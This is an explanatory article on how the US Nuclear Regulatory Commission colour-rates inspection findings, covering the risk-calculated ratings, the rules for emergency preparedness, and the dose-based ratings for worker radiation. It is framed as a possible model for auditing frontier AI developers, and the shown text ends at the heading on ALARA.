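# How the NRC rates safety findings without a risk model, and what this offers frontier AI oversight

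## How the NRC rates inspection findings and where its risk models stop

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear power plants. Since 2000 it has overseen operating reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process (ROP). NRC inspectors look for lapses by the licensee, the company licensed to operate the plant. When they find a lapse that matters, the agency gives it a colour: Green for very low safety or security significance, White for low, Yellow for moderate, Red for high. The NRC watches a plant more closely when the colour is worse.

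NRC staff can calculate the colour rating for a lapse such as a broken pump. They use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that computes the frequency of accidents from the failure rates of equipment and people, to work out how much the lapse raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. The NRC has no such calculation for many other lapses, so it rates them using written standards, dose limits, decision trees and staff judgement. Regulators and auditors of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also lack a mature risk model, so the methods the NRC uses in place of calculation may be useful to them.

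### Cornerstones, colours and the Action Matrix

The NRC judges each plant in seven areas, which it calls cornerstones. *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026), the NRC procedure inspectors use to sort new problems, sets an objective for each one. The initiating events cornerstone aims to limit upsets that challenge safety systems. Mitigating systems covers the equipment that responds to those upsets, and barrier integrity covers the fuel cladding, coolant system and containment that keep radioactive material in. Emergency preparedness concerns the licensee's ability to protect the public during a radiological emergency. Occupational and public radiation safety cover workers and the public, respectively, during routine operation. Security covers sabotage and the theft or loss of radiological materials.

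The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix, which it revised in May 2026, to decide how to respond to findings of each colour. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a plant with only Green findings sits in column 1 and receives the baseline inspections that every plant receives. A White finding moves it to column 2 and brings a supplemental inspection, unless the licensee discovered the problem itself, in which case the plant stays in column 1. One Yellow finding moves a plant to column 3, which brings a broader inspection and a meeting with the head of the NRC's regional office or a delegate. Several Yellows at once, or a single Red, move it to column 4, where the NRC expects the licensee to have outsiders assess its safety culture and to meet the agency's commissioners within about six months. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant, it moves the plant to column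 5 and orders it to shut down. A finding counts until the licensee has met all the objectives of the follow-up inspection. Performance indicators, which are statistics that licensees report every quarter, also have colours and count alongside the findings.

The Matrix rules are the same for every cornerstone. A Yellow for emergency planning moves a plant to column 3 just as a Yellow for a failed pump does, so ratings made without a risk calculation have the same consequences as calculated ones, whether or not the colours mean the same thing in every area.

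### From an inspector's observation to a final letter

A recent case at V.C. Summer, a reactor in South Carolina, went through the full rating process and ended in a white finding. According to *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*, a news report reposted on the industry forum NukeWorker, the licensee had failed since 2017 to plan or perform preventive maintenance under written instructions on a valve linkage in the turbine-driven emergency feedwater system. This system supplies cooling water when the normal supply fails.

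An inspector starts with what the NRC calls an issue of concern, an observation that might affect safety or security. The inspector then asks whether it stems from a performance deficiency, which is a failure to meet a requirement or standard that the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The deficiency is never the broken equipment itself. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual chapter that governs the ratings, gives the example of a safety pump that does not work. The broken pump is a "degraded condition", and the deficiency is the failure to write an adequate maintenance procedure. If a pump fails at random and nobody was at fault, the failure gets no colour under this process, however dangerous it was, and other NRC programmes must handle it.

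The inspector next decides whether the deficiency is minor or more than minor. The NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023) has a case in which a shift manager forgets an hourly update to a state agency during a declared event. If the omission did not affect the agency's ability to function, it is minor. If it hampered the agency's response, it is more than minor. Licensees must correct minor problems too, but inspectors normally leave them out of their reports. A deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding and receives a colour. (In May 2026 the NRC moved this test into the rating procedures themselves and re-evaluated its criteria.)

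The cornerstone determines which appendix of Inspection Manual Chapter 0609 the inspector uses. The chapter sets out the significance determination process (SDP), the NRC's procedure for turning a finding into a colour. If a deficiency affects several cornerstones, the inspector and managers use their judgement to choose one. The inspector then applies the appendix's screening criteria, and if the finding is Green, the rating ends there. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter to the operator of a Michigan reactor, reports two such findings. The agency treated the violations as non-cited and gave the company 30 days to contest them.

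A finding that does not screen to Green goes to managers. An Inspection Finding Review Board normally meets first to agree on what the deficiency was and how to assess it. The Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP), made up of NRC managers and specialists, then chooses a preliminary colour. The licensee can respond at a public conference or in writing. The panel then decides, and the NRC sends a final letter, which the licensee may appeal. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. It met that goal at V.C. Summer, where the inspection began in November 2025 and the NRC issued the final White finding on 29 June 2026, at most 240 days later.

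The NRC does not negotiate these results with the licensee. In its *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), the agency takes sole responsibility for each one. Its staff must consider what the licensee submits and must justify any colour above Green, but they need not prove every assumption.

### The calculation

Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. Every plant has a baseline CDF, and the measure of a finding is the increase above it. The NRC uses a companion measure, large early release frequency (LERF), for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early, and sets its limits ten times lower. The NRC gives each colour a numerical band and a description in words:

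| Colour | Increase in CDF, per reactor-year | Increase in LERF, per reactor-year | Meaning in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 in 10,000,000 | Objectives fully met, nominal risk |
| White | above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | above that, up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Objectives met, minimal reduction in safety margin |
| Yellow | above that, up to 1 in 10,000 | above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | Objectives met, significant reduction in safety margin |
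| Red | more than 1 in 10,000 | more than 1 in 100,000 | Possibly an unacceptable loss of safety margin |

Few findings need the full calculation. For a reactor at power, the NRC's *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (2020) starts with screening questions. One is whether the equipment was out of action for longer than the plant's technical specifications allow. The NRC concedes that those time limits did not necessarily come from risk studies, but operating experience has shown that shorter outages rarely matter. If none of the questions applies, the finding is Green. If any does, inspectors and a senior reactor analyst, who specializes in risk models, carry out a detailed risk evaluation, usually with the NRC's own computer model of that plant.

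The analyst needs to know how long the degraded condition lasted, which the NRC calls the exposure time. The new annual CDF is a weighted average:

new CDF = (CDF while degraded × share of the year degraded) + (baseline CDF × rest of the year)

The NRC's printed formula multiplies both terms by the same share of the year. That must be a mistake, because the accompanying text describes a weighted average.

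Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has a baseline CDF of 20 per million reactor-years, which rises to 100 per million while one emergency pump is out of service. If the pump is out for 36.5 days, a tenth of a year, the CDF for the year is 100 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 28 per million. That is an increase of 8 per million, so the finding is White. If the licensee had noticed after four days, the increase would have been about 0.9 per million and the finding Green. After 73 days, it would have been 16 per million and the finding Yellow. How long the equipment is out of service matters as much as which equipment it is, and an inspector often has to infer when it stopped working.

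The calculation is different when the deficiency caused an event, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown. The analyst sets that event's frequency to 1 because it happened, sets the frequencies of all other initiating events to zero, and computes the probability that core damage would have followed. The analyst then subtracts the baseline probability, and the result determines the finding's colour.

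Each finding is rated separately. If two unrelated deficiencies overlap in time, the analyst rates each as though the other did not exist, and the two ratings are combined later in the Action Matrix. A plant with both problems could be in much more danger than either rating suggests.

The NRC describes the model as an approximation and argues that the bands, each a factor of ten wide, absorb much of the uncertainty. This works for a result in the middle of a band, but the 8 per million in the example is near the top of White, and an analyst who estimated the degraded CDF at 125 per million instead of 100 would rate the finding Yellow. Outsiders cannot easily check such estimates because the NRC has restricted public access to its plant-specific models since the attacks of September 2001.

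### Sirens, doses and gates

A PRA models a chain of events in which something disrupts the plant, the systems that should respond fail, and the core overheats. A lapse changes the result only if it makes some event in that chain more likely.

An emergency siren neither prevents nor causes core damage, so a broken one adds zero to the core damage frequency (CDF). A rating based on CDF would therefore always be Green, even if the failure would have left the whole town around the plant without a warning. Emergency preparedness is meant to limit harm after core damage, where the model ends.

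A worker who enters a highly radioactive room without proper controls may receive a serious dose while the reactor runs normally, with no accident. The occupational cornerstone concerns routine operation, and core damage frequency cannot measure this kind of harm.

An unlocked gate may well create a path to core damage, since an intruder could wreck safety equipment, but analysts have no usable probability for it. Unlike a pump failure, an attack may happen precisely because the gate is open, and there is no body of past attacks on reactors from which to estimate a rate. The NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) therefore starts from the design basis threat, an attacker that the NRC defines in advance and that every plant must be able to defend against.

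The risk models also have gaps close to the reactor. The NRC keeps no PRA models for spent fuel pools, the water basins that hold used fuel. It does not expect a leak in the radiation barrier of a control room or fuel building to change either CDF or LERF. The table lists the appendices in Chapter 0609 and the kind of method each one uses.

| Area | Appendix | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor at power, including fuel handling | A | Screening questions, then calculated change in CDF |
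| Emergency preparedness | B | Planning standards, with tests for lost or degraded functions |
| Worker radiation | C | Doses and fixed limits |
| Public radiation | D | Doses and fixed tests of effluent, monitoring and transport programmes |
| Security | E | Decision tree; non-public procedures for mock attacks and cyber security |
| Fire protection | F | Fixed criteria around a risk calculation |
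| Reactor shut down | G | Screening, risk approximation, then detailed risk analysis |
| Containment | H | Change in LERF |
| Operator requalification | I | Fixed criteria |
| Steam generator tubes | J | Limits on tube strength and leakage, with risk analysis |
| Risk assessment for maintenance | K | Size of the risk that the licensee underestimated |
| Large-area damage | L | Fixed criteria |
| Findings that fit no other appendix | M | Judgement against a list of qualitative attributes |

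### "Risk-informed" and "risk-based"

The NRC describes the whole process as risk-informed, including the parts without a risk calculation. It defines a risk-based decision as one that rests solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, and a risk-informed decision as one that also uses qualitative insights and other relevant information.

This distinction is less clear for the calculated colours. The NRC acknowledges that its approach might count as risk-based under the strict definition, since a number and a threshold largely determine the result. It responds that the inspectors, analysts and managers involved understand the assumptions behind the number and can challenge them, and that the review panel considers qualitative factors that raise or lower the risk. But staff can understand a number without weighing other factors against it. The agency had reason to limit such factors,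 because managers' general impressions of a licensee's programmes had brought a good deal of subjectivity into oversight before the ROP.

For the appendices without a calculation, "risk-informed" means that NRC experts used their judgement when they wrote the criteria. An inspector who later applies a flowchart has much less room for judgement. The agency considers a result objective if different people reach it from the same inputs and assumptions, and a fixed criterion can meet that standard without a probability. The NRC therefore wants departures from its flowcharts to be extremely rare. A panel that departs from one must document its reasons, and it must not let the case set a new threshold or serve on its own as a precedent.

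## Emergency preparedness findings rated by planning standard

Every US power reactor must have an emergency plan that sets out how the licensee would recognise a radiological emergency, alert state and local authorities, and advise them whether to evacuate or shelter the people nearby. Inspectors rate lapses in these plans under the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), Appendix B of Chapter 0609, whose current version took effect on 18 May 2026. The inspector asks which of 16 planning standards the lapse affects and whether the plan would still work in an emergency, and does not use accident frequency in the rating.

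### Why accident probability drops out

The NRC holds that the probability of an accident "has no relevance" to how it rates an emergency preparedness finding. It therefore doesn't rate a broken siren by multiplying the harm it could cause by the chance of an accident in which people need to hear it. Once a licensee has to use its emergency plan for real, the accident has already happened and its probability is 1. The NRC also treats emergency planning as part of defence in depth, the principle of having several independent layers of protection so that safety never rests on one alone. It requires emergency plans out of prudence, as it does containment buildings, and not because a calculation showed that they were worth having. The plans also have to cover many accidents that differ in size and timing, and an unlikely accident may be the worst of them.

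The reasoning is easier to see as a formula:

expected extra harm = chance of an accident × extra harm if the accident happens

The NRC assumes that an accident happens and ranks emergency planning lapses only by the extra harm they would cause. If the chance of an accident is the same for every lapse at a plant, leaving it out does not change their order. But leaving it out makes these lapses hard to compare with those in other areas, because a Yellow rating for emergency planning, unlike one for a failed pump, does not represent a calculated rise in core damage frequency.

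The inspector must also ignore the circumstances in which the lapse was found. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives the example of a plant that is already shut down when someone finds a fault in a criterion for declaring emergencies at full power. The shutdown does not affect the rating, because the same fault could have mattered on another day.

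### The sixteen planning standards

The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.47(b) lists the 16 planning standards. They are worded broadly because they apply to state and local authorities as well as licensees, so the NRC has written one or more functions for each standard, stating what the plan must be able to accomplish. Program elements are the particular procedures, equipment and staff that carry out these functions. A plan can fail on one or even a few program elements and still accomplish the function.

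Four standards are risk-significant: classifying the emergency, notifying authorities and the public, assessing radiation doses, and recommending protective actions for the public. A group of NRC staff and industry specialists chose them, with input from members of the public. The NRC singles them out because they directly affect whether the licensee can give the authorities an accurate recommendation in time. Staffing and emergency facilities get special treatment. The NRC counts them as risk-significant when it rates findings, since a control room with too few people, or an emergency centre that does not work, can disable any of the four. (Elsewhere in the same procedure the NRC still labels these two standards non-risk-significant, which looks like an editing slip.)

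The table gives the 2026 ratings for lapses that come to light in inspections, including minor ones, which get no colour.

| Standard | Subject | Function lost | Function degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responsibility for the response | Green | Minor |
| 2 | On-site staffing | Yellow if standard 4, 5, 9 or 10 is lost as a result | White |
| 3 | Outside help and resources | Green | Minor |
| 4 | Emergency classification | Yellow | White |
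| 5 | Notification of authorities and public | Yellow | White |
| 6 | Communications among responders | Green | Minor |
| 7 | Public information | Green | Minor |
| 8 | Facilities and equipment | White, or Yellow if standard 4, 5, 9 or 10 is lost as a result | Green, or White if one of those four is degraded as a result |
| 9 | Dose assessment | Yellow | White |
| 10 | Protective actions for the public | Yellow | White |
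| 10 | Protective actions for emergency workers, and potassium iodide | Green | Minor |
| 11 | Radiation exposure of emergency workers | Green | Minor |
| 12 | Medical care for contaminated casualties | Green | Minor |
| 13 | Recovery and re-entry | No examples | Minor |
| 14 | Drills and exercises | Green, or White for some weaknesses in risk-significant areas | No separate rating |
| 15 | Training | Green | Minor |
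| 16 | Upkeep of the plan | No examples | Green or minor |

These colours are starting points. Before rating a finding above Green, the inspector must consider every relevant mitigating factor and discuss the case with NRC headquarters.

### Failure to comply: lapses found in inspection

The NRC calls a lapse in preparedness a failure to comply. Usually an inspector finds it during routine work, or the licensee finds and reports it. The inspector identifies the function the lapse affects. If the broken requirement supports no planning standard, the problem is minor. Otherwise the inspector looks for a match in a table of examples for that standard. If none fits, the inspector uses the definitions of "lost" and "degraded" and consults headquarters and other regional specialists. This keeps unusual cases out of Appendix M, the NRC's method for findings that fit no other tool. If a lapse affects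 several functions, the inspector rates each one.

A function is lost when the plan's defects are so serious that the licensee would not accomplish the function in a real emergency. It is degraded when there is "reasonable assurance" that the licensee would still accomplish it, though less well. The NRC says the main difference is delay and its effect on the licensee's ability to produce an accurate and timely recommendation for the public.

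The licensee must be able to alert the responsible state and local agencies within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. In the examples for notification, the finding is Yellow if the licensee could reach none of them in time, White if it could reach only some, and Green if it could make the first call but not the follow-up calls. For public warning, losing both the primary and the backup means of alerting people is Yellow within 5 miles and White between 5 and 10 miles. Losing only the backup is Green.

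A siren system may also decay slowly through poor testing and maintenance, and for that the NRC combines the share of the system that is out with the length of the outage:

| Rating | Whole system out | Over 45 days | Over 90 days | Over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 35 days | more than 80% out | more than 40% out | more than 20% out |
| White | 25 days | more than 48% out | more than 24% out | more than 12% out |

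Multiplying each percentage by its number of days gives nearly the same result across each row. For Yellow, the result is equivalent to about 36 days of total siren silence, or a tenth of a year. For White, it is about 22 days, except in the first column, where it is 25. In effect, the NRC has built a small exposure calculation into a procedure that contains no risk model. A single siren that works less than 70% of the time over a year because of poor or late repairs is a Green finding.

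The NRC includes such figures "to inject objectivity and thus consistency" into the ratings. Inspectors should apply them unless there are extenuating circumstances, and the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel must agree to any exception. Other standards use figures in the same way. For example, if one of the plant's main emergency centres cannot perform one of its key functions and the licensee has not arranged a substitute, the finding is Green after 24 hours and White after 7 days.

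Some ratings do not depend on how long a problem lasted. A wrong criterion that would cause staff to miss the most serious class of emergency is rated Yellow whether it was in place for a month or for years. The NRC may use its enforcement discretion for old engineering errors, normally those made more than three years ago, that have no reasonable link to the licensee's present performance.

### Backups, stopgaps and the clock

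The time of discovery can also decide whether a function counts as lost or degraded. It is the moment when the licensee "knew or should have known" about the problem. If an audit, a log review or an NRC warning should have revealed the problem earlier, the NRC counts from that missed opportunity, so a licensee gains nothing by ignoring a problem and discovering it late.

A mitigating factor is something that existed before discovery and would have helped the licensee accomplish the function anyway, such as a backup in the approved plan. It can mean that the function counts as degraded rather than lost.

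A compensatory measure is a stopgap that the licensee adopts after discovering a problem. It counts only if the example for that standard allows it and the licensee puts it in place before the time limit expires. It must perform the lost function in a reasonably comparable way. In one NRC example, a company microwave link replaces a failed telephone bridge and still reaches every outside agency without significant delay. Staff must know about the measure and normally have training in it, and the licensee must be working on the permanent repair. When a hurricane or planned outage caused the problem, the NRC accepts some measures for as long as repairs proceed with priority. For sirens, the NRC also asks the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which approves the design of public warning systems, to review the measure first.

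Backups and stopgaps can lower a finding's colour, but the licensee is still out of compliance. The 2026 edition calls such mitigating factors "risk informing" and has no matching list of aggravating factors that could raise a colour.

### A faulty radiation monitor

Licensees declare emergencies in four classes, from least to most serious: Notification of Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. For each condition that calls for a declaration, the plan lists one or more emergency action levels, which are the readings or observations by which the crew recognizes the condition.

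In the NRC's example, either of two action levels can reveal a release of radioactive material. One is the reading on a monitor in the discharge stream, and the other is a laboratory result from a sample of the same stream. The licensee finds that the monitor is giving wrong readings, which is a noncompliance. The crew could still declare the emergency from the sample, but drawing and analysing it takes time. The NRC says the function may be degraded rather than lost.

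The colour then depends on which class of emergency the faulty monitor would have hidden.

| Class of emergency | No other action level would reveal it | Another would reveal it late | Another would reveal it within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Emergency | Yellow | White | Green |
| Site Area Emergency | White | Green | No example |
| Alert or Unusual Event | Green | Green | No example |

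If the monitor is used to declare a General Emergency, the finding is White. It would be Yellow if the plan did not include sample analysis as an alternative, and Green if the alternative were a second instrument with an immediate reading, because the crew would then meet the 15-minute limit. Sampling introduced only after an inspector found the fault would not count as a mitigating factor, and the classification examples give no credit for compensatory measures.

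The table gives higher colours to more serious emergencies, although these are also rarer. The NRC considers the class of emergency here because a faulty action level matters only if that class occurs, whereas a notification failure could affect every class.

### Failure to implement: lapses in a real emergency

If the plan was sound but the licensee's staff did not carry it out during an actual radiological emergency, the NRC calls this a failure to implement. The inspector identifies the planning standard involved and checks whether the error prevented the licensee from carrying out part of the plan. Many errors don't have that effect. In one of the NRC's examples, a repair team had to go back for its tools but finished the job. In another, engineers misdiagnosed the accident but colleagues corrected them. A late notification is generally not a finding either, if staff were busy with necessary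 safety work and the authorities still had time to protect the public.

The rating depends on the class of the emergency and on whether the standard is risk-significant. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2015), the previous edition, has these colours:

| Class of emergency | Risk-significant standard | Other standard |
|---|---|---|
| General Emergency | Red | Yellow |
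| Site Area Emergency | Yellow | White |
| Alert | White | Green |
| Unusual Event | Green | Green |

The 2026 edition uses the same two inputs. A finding under any of the 16 standards can still be rated above Green after an actual event, but individual colours may differ from those in the 2015 edition.

If the licensee declared too low an emergency class, the inspector rates the finding using the class it should have declared. Otherwise a crew could reduce its own rating by underestimating the accident. Errors that follow from the wrong declaration do not become separate findings. For example, if a crew declares an Unusual Event instead of an Alert and so does not call in extra staff, the inspector rates only the misclassification. If a bad procedure or poor training caused the error, the inspector also rates it as a failure to comply and uses the more severe of the two colours.

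Declaring too high an emergency level can also harm people, because evacuation carries health risks and brings no benefit if there is no dose to avoid. Such a declaration is at least a Green finding. It may be White if officials responded with measures short of evacuation, such as sheltering or closing schools early, and Yellow if they evacuated the public. The NRC considers Green if the officials' response was clearly inappropriate, such as evacuating the whole planning zone for an Alert. If an inspector finds, with no emergency under way, a classification process that would cause needless protective measures, the finding is White, or Green if the process would cause only a needless declaration.

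The NRC rates failures in real emergencies more severely than lapses found in inspections, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the probability of an accident is 1. It explains that a lapse found in routine inspection "has only a prospective impact" on the public, meaning that the accident might never happen. If inspectors assumed that it had happened, a notification system that could reach nobody would get the same colour in an inspection as in a real General Emergency. Instead it gets Yellow in the inspection and, under the 2015 colours, Red in the emergency. The NRC leaves out the probability of an accident when it compares inspection lapses with one another, but roughly accounts for it when it compares them with failures in real events.

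### Weaknesses that a licensee misses in its own exercises

Real radiological emergencies are rare, so most evidence about a licensee's response comes from drills and exercises. After each, the licensee must hold a critique, a formal assessment of how its staff performed. A weakness is performance that would have prevented staff from carrying out the emergency plan effectively in a real emergency.

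If the licensee identifies the weakness itself and starts correcting it, there is normally no finding. The NRC reasons that penalizing licensees for finding weaknesses would discourage them from looking. The exception is a performance so poor that the NRC requires a remedial exercise, which is itself a Green finding. The performance deficiency is the failure to notice or correct the weakness, so before mentioning a weakness, an inspector must find out whether the licensee will record it.

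The rating of a missed weakness depends partly on a performance indicator that tracks how often staff classify emergencies, notify authorities and recommend protective actions correctly and on time. The indicator is Green if they succeed at least 90% of the time. Licensees supply the data from their own critiques, so a critique that misses failures also inflates the indicator.

| Missed weakness | Rating |
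|---|---|
| Full-scale exercise, risk-significant standard, and the NRC judges that staff failed an attempt that the indicator counts | White |
| Full-scale exercise, risk-significant standard, but the attempt succeeded | Green |
| Full-scale exercise, any other standard | Green |
| Limited drill, any standard | Green |

If staff declare the right emergency from wrong information, the NRC expects the critique to record that as a weakness too, since the same reasoning could fail in other circumstances. Inspectors must also watch for exercise controllers who hide a weakness by coaching the participants. The NRC's table of examples adds a second way to reach White, for a missed weakness that damaged a risk-significant function in an evaluated exercise, even if the indicator does not count it.

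Licensees typically correct weaknesses within 90 days for risk-significant standards and 180 days for others, periods the NRC treats as guidelines. Failure to correct a weakness in classification, notification or protective actions is a White finding unless the performance indicator is already below 90%, which brings closer oversight by itself. For dose assessment, which the indicator does not track directly, the finding is White if the weakness recurs in more than about 10% of attempts. For the other standards, it is Green above the same threshold. Below that threshold, the problem is minor. A single repetition, or a single good performance by a well-drilled team, is not enough to show whether the correction worked.

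### The 2003 and 2026 rules compared

Under the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2003), the loss of any planning standard's function could lead to extra NRC oversight. Under the 2026 rules, a lapse found in inspection can lead to extra oversight only if it involves a risk-significant standard or one of the two standards with special treatment.

| Lapse found in inspection | 2003 | 2026 |
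|---|---|---|
| Loss of a risk-significant function | Yellow | Yellow |
| Degraded risk-significant function | White | White |
| Loss of a function under one of the other ten standards | White | Green |
| No hospital or ambulance service has agreed to treat contaminated casualties | White | Green |
| Lapsed training leaves a key emergency role without round-the-clock cover | White | Green |
| An agreement on medical support has lapsed, but the provider is still willing | Green | Minor |

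NRC staff proposed the change on 22 September 2022 (*Commission Papers (SECY) for 2022*, 2022). Commissioner Crowell's voting sheet, *SECY-22-0089*, describes the proposal as limiting findings above Green to the four risk-significant standards and the two that directly affect how a licensee carries out its plan. The Commission approved it on 9 February 2023 (Clark, *Staff Requirements*, 2023). The rules took effect more than three years later.

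The NRC says the functions of the other ten standards have no direct impact on public risk, so it does not need to separate White lapses from Green ones under those standards. If one of these lapses harms a risk-significant function, the inspector rates it under that function. For example, if all of a plant's telephone links to outside agencies were dead for two days with no substitute, the finding would be Green under the communications standard. But if the licensee could no longer alert any agency within 15 minutes, it would be Yellow under notification. This rule protects against the most obvious mistakes, provided inspectors trace the effects of each lapse to the other standards.

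The case is weaker because the NRC also describes the ten as "just as important for making a reasonable assurance determination". Before it grants an operating licence, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the licensee can and will protect the public. Exercise ratings now depend less on reasonable assurance than they did. If staff perform so badly in an exercise that the NRC cannot find reasonable assurance, it requires a remedial exercise. Such a performance was a White finding in 2015 and is Green in 2026. The NRC still requires the remedial exercise, and a missed weakness in a risk-significant area can still be White, but the poor performance itself no longer moves the plant out of column 1 of the Action Matrix.

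### Judging what is lost and what is degraded

For the risk-significant standards, a lost function is rated Yellow and leads to a broad inspection, while a degraded function is rated White and leads to a limited one. Choosing between them depends on predicting how people would cope with an accident that has not occurred. The NRC attaches no number to "reasonable assurance" and tells analysts that they will have to use judgement.

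The examples do not always determine a finding's color. For dose assessment, the loss of all equipment, including backups, for more than 24 hours is Yellow if the licensee "has no capability" for immediate assessment and White if the licensee has arranged no compensatory measures. A plant with no working equipment and no substitute fits both descriptions. A process for projecting doses is Yellow if it is "incapable" of supporting the right recommendation and White if it is "compromised", yet the NRC illustrates both with a failure to recommend an evacuation. It adds that a delay may indicate White, and tells inspectors to consult headquarters.

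A needless recommendation to evacuate could be rated Green under protective actions, White under classification if the licensee would make it because it had declared too high an emergency level, or Yellow or White under dose assessment if a faulty projection would cause it. The inspector has to rate every function that a lapse affects, so the result may depend on how far back the inspector traces the cause. In 2015 the NRC added an example of an overly cautious recommendation after problems arose in an enforcement case, EA 15-072.

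Judgement matters least where the NRC has set a time limit or a count. Two inspectors who agree that a siren system was silent for 40 days because of poor maintenance will both rate the finding Yellow. For the faulty monitor, the 15-minute limit narrows the dispute to how long a crew would take to draw and analyse a sample, which a drill can measure. Dose projection has no comparable test. The NRC tells inspectors that a lapse should be rated no higher than Green if it changes neither the declared class nor the recommendation, but allows a higher rating if the lapse could have changed either one in different circumstances.

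## Radiation protection findings rated by dose, limit and loss of control

In radiation protection, unlike emergency planning, NRC inspectors can measure dose and compare it with a legal limit. Dose is the amount of radiation a person receives, weighted for the harm it does. The NRC measures it in rem, while most other countries use the sievert (100 rem) or the millisievert (mSv), a thousandth of a sievert. The annual limit is 5 rem (50 mSv) for a plant worker and 0.1 rem (1 mSv) for a member of the public.

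The NRC based these limits on an estimate of risk. It set the worker limit in 1991 so that the risk of dying from a cancer caused by the job would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation, according to a rule it proposed in July 2026. It assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. On that assumption, 10 rem adds twice as much risk as 5 rem, so a colour based on dose tracks harm to a person more directly than one based on a planning standard.

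The thresholds between colours are less scientific. Panels of experts set them when the NRC designed the ROP. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Public Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2021), the panels based them partly on the response they thought the agency should make to each kind of lapse.

### Screening worker findings

Inspectors rate lapses in protecting workers under the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026), Appendix C of Chapter 0609, whose current version took effect on 3 August 2026. It now opens with its own test for minor problems, which the NRC added so that potentially serious lapses reach the flowchart and failed safeguards stay on record. A deficiency is more than minor if any of these is true:

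- Someone received a dose above a legal limit, or there was a substantial potential for this to happen.
- One person received at least 0.1 rem (1 mSv) of unplanned dose.
- One of the licensee's barriers failed: identifying hazards, controlling them, or monitoring workers' doses.

A failure of either of the first two barriers counts only if the dose rate was at least 1 rem (10 mSv) per hour at 30 centimetres, enough for a worker to reach the yearly limit in five hours, or if the air contained 100 times the NRC's reference concentration of radioactive material. A missed survey in a room at 0.5 rem per hour is minor unless someone received 0.1 rem because of it or could easily have exceeded a limit.

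The monitoring barrier fails if the licensee skips required monitoring or has a "compromised ability to assess dose". The latter covers faulty dosimeters, badly calibrated instruments and misread body-contamination tests that left, or could have left, more than 0.1 rem of external dose unrecorded. For inhaled or swallowed radioactive material, the threshold is 2% of the annual intake limit.

### Six steps to a colour

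The inspector first asks whether anyone exceeded a dose limit. If nobody did, the finding is Green and the rating ends. If someone did, the inspector checks whether the dose came from a "hot particle", a speck of radioactive material that irradiates a small patch of skin. These doses have a separate skin limit and receive lower colour ratings because the harm is local. For other doses, the colour depends on how far the dose exceeded the limit and whether an external dose was received in a very high radiation area.

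The rem figures in the table apply to the yearly whole-body limit. The 2008 colours come from the previous edition of the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process*.

| Worker finding | 2008 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, up to twice the limit (5 to 10 rem, 50 to 100 mSv) | White | White |
| The same, from external radiation in a very high radiation area | Yellow | Yellow |
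| More than 2 and up to 5 times the limit (10 to 25 rem, 100 to 250 mSv) | Yellow | Yellow |
| More than 5 times the limit (over 25 rem, 250 mSv) | Red | Red |
| Hot particle, up to 5 times the skin limit | White | White |
| Hot particle, more than 5 times the skin limit | Yellow | Yellow |
| Substantial potential for overexposure | White | Green |
| The same, from external radiation in a very high radiation area | Yellow | Green |
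| Compromised ability to assess dose | White | Green |
| Poor dose planning on a job above 25 person-rem, at a plant with high collective dose | White | At most Green |

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2005) explains why the location of an overexposure matters. In a very high radiation area with a dose rate of 500 rads per hour (for most external radiation, a rad is about a rem), a worker can receive 25 rem in three minutes, so a small overexposure there could become a Red one within minutes. In 2005 the NRC rated every overexposure at least Yellow, except those from hot particles. In 2008 it introduced the White band for doses up to twice the limit.

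### Near misses and lost measurements

The NRC finds a substantial potential for overexposure when only luck kept a dose within the limit. The inspector asks whether a minor change in circumstances would have put the dose over the limit. This includes whether the worker could reasonably have stayed longer or stood closer, whether the source could have been stronger, and whether the worker was shielded only by equipment that happened to be in the way.

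In one of the NRC's examples, a worker in a spent fuel transfer canal, the channel through which a plant moves used fuel, violated the work permit by picking up a piece of radioactive debris. The worker's dose stayed within the limits. But nothing prevented the worker from instead picking up similar, more radioactive debris in the same area, which would have given a dose above the limit.

Under the 2008 rules, the inspector would have found no overexposure but a substantial potential for one, so the finding would have been White, or Yellow for external exposure in a very high radiation area. Under the 2026 rules, the near miss makes the deficiency more than minor, but the finding is Green because nobody exceeded a limit. If the worker had picked up the other piece and received a hypothetical whole-body dose of 8 rem, the finding would be White under either edition. It would be Yellow at 12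 rem and Red at 30 rem.

Both editions contain the sentence "No credit is given for luck", but in the 2026 edition this holds only for the screening. In the canal case, the plant now gets a Green finding or a higher one depending on which of two pieces of debris the worker chose, although the licensee's controls were equally poor either way. The NRC is stricter about emergency planning, where it rates a notification system that could reach nobody as Yellow even if no accident happens.

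The change removes a difficult judgement, because two inspectors can disagree about whether a different outcome was "reasonable" but will usually agree on a dosimeter reading. However, a plant whose dosimeters fail may have no reading to show that a worker exceeded the limit. In 2008 such a failure could be rated White as a compromised ability to assess dose, provided the failure to account for doses was "chronic". The 2026 definition drops that word and so covers more cases, but they can no longer be rated above Green unless someone reconstructs the dose and finds an overexposure.

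### ALARA

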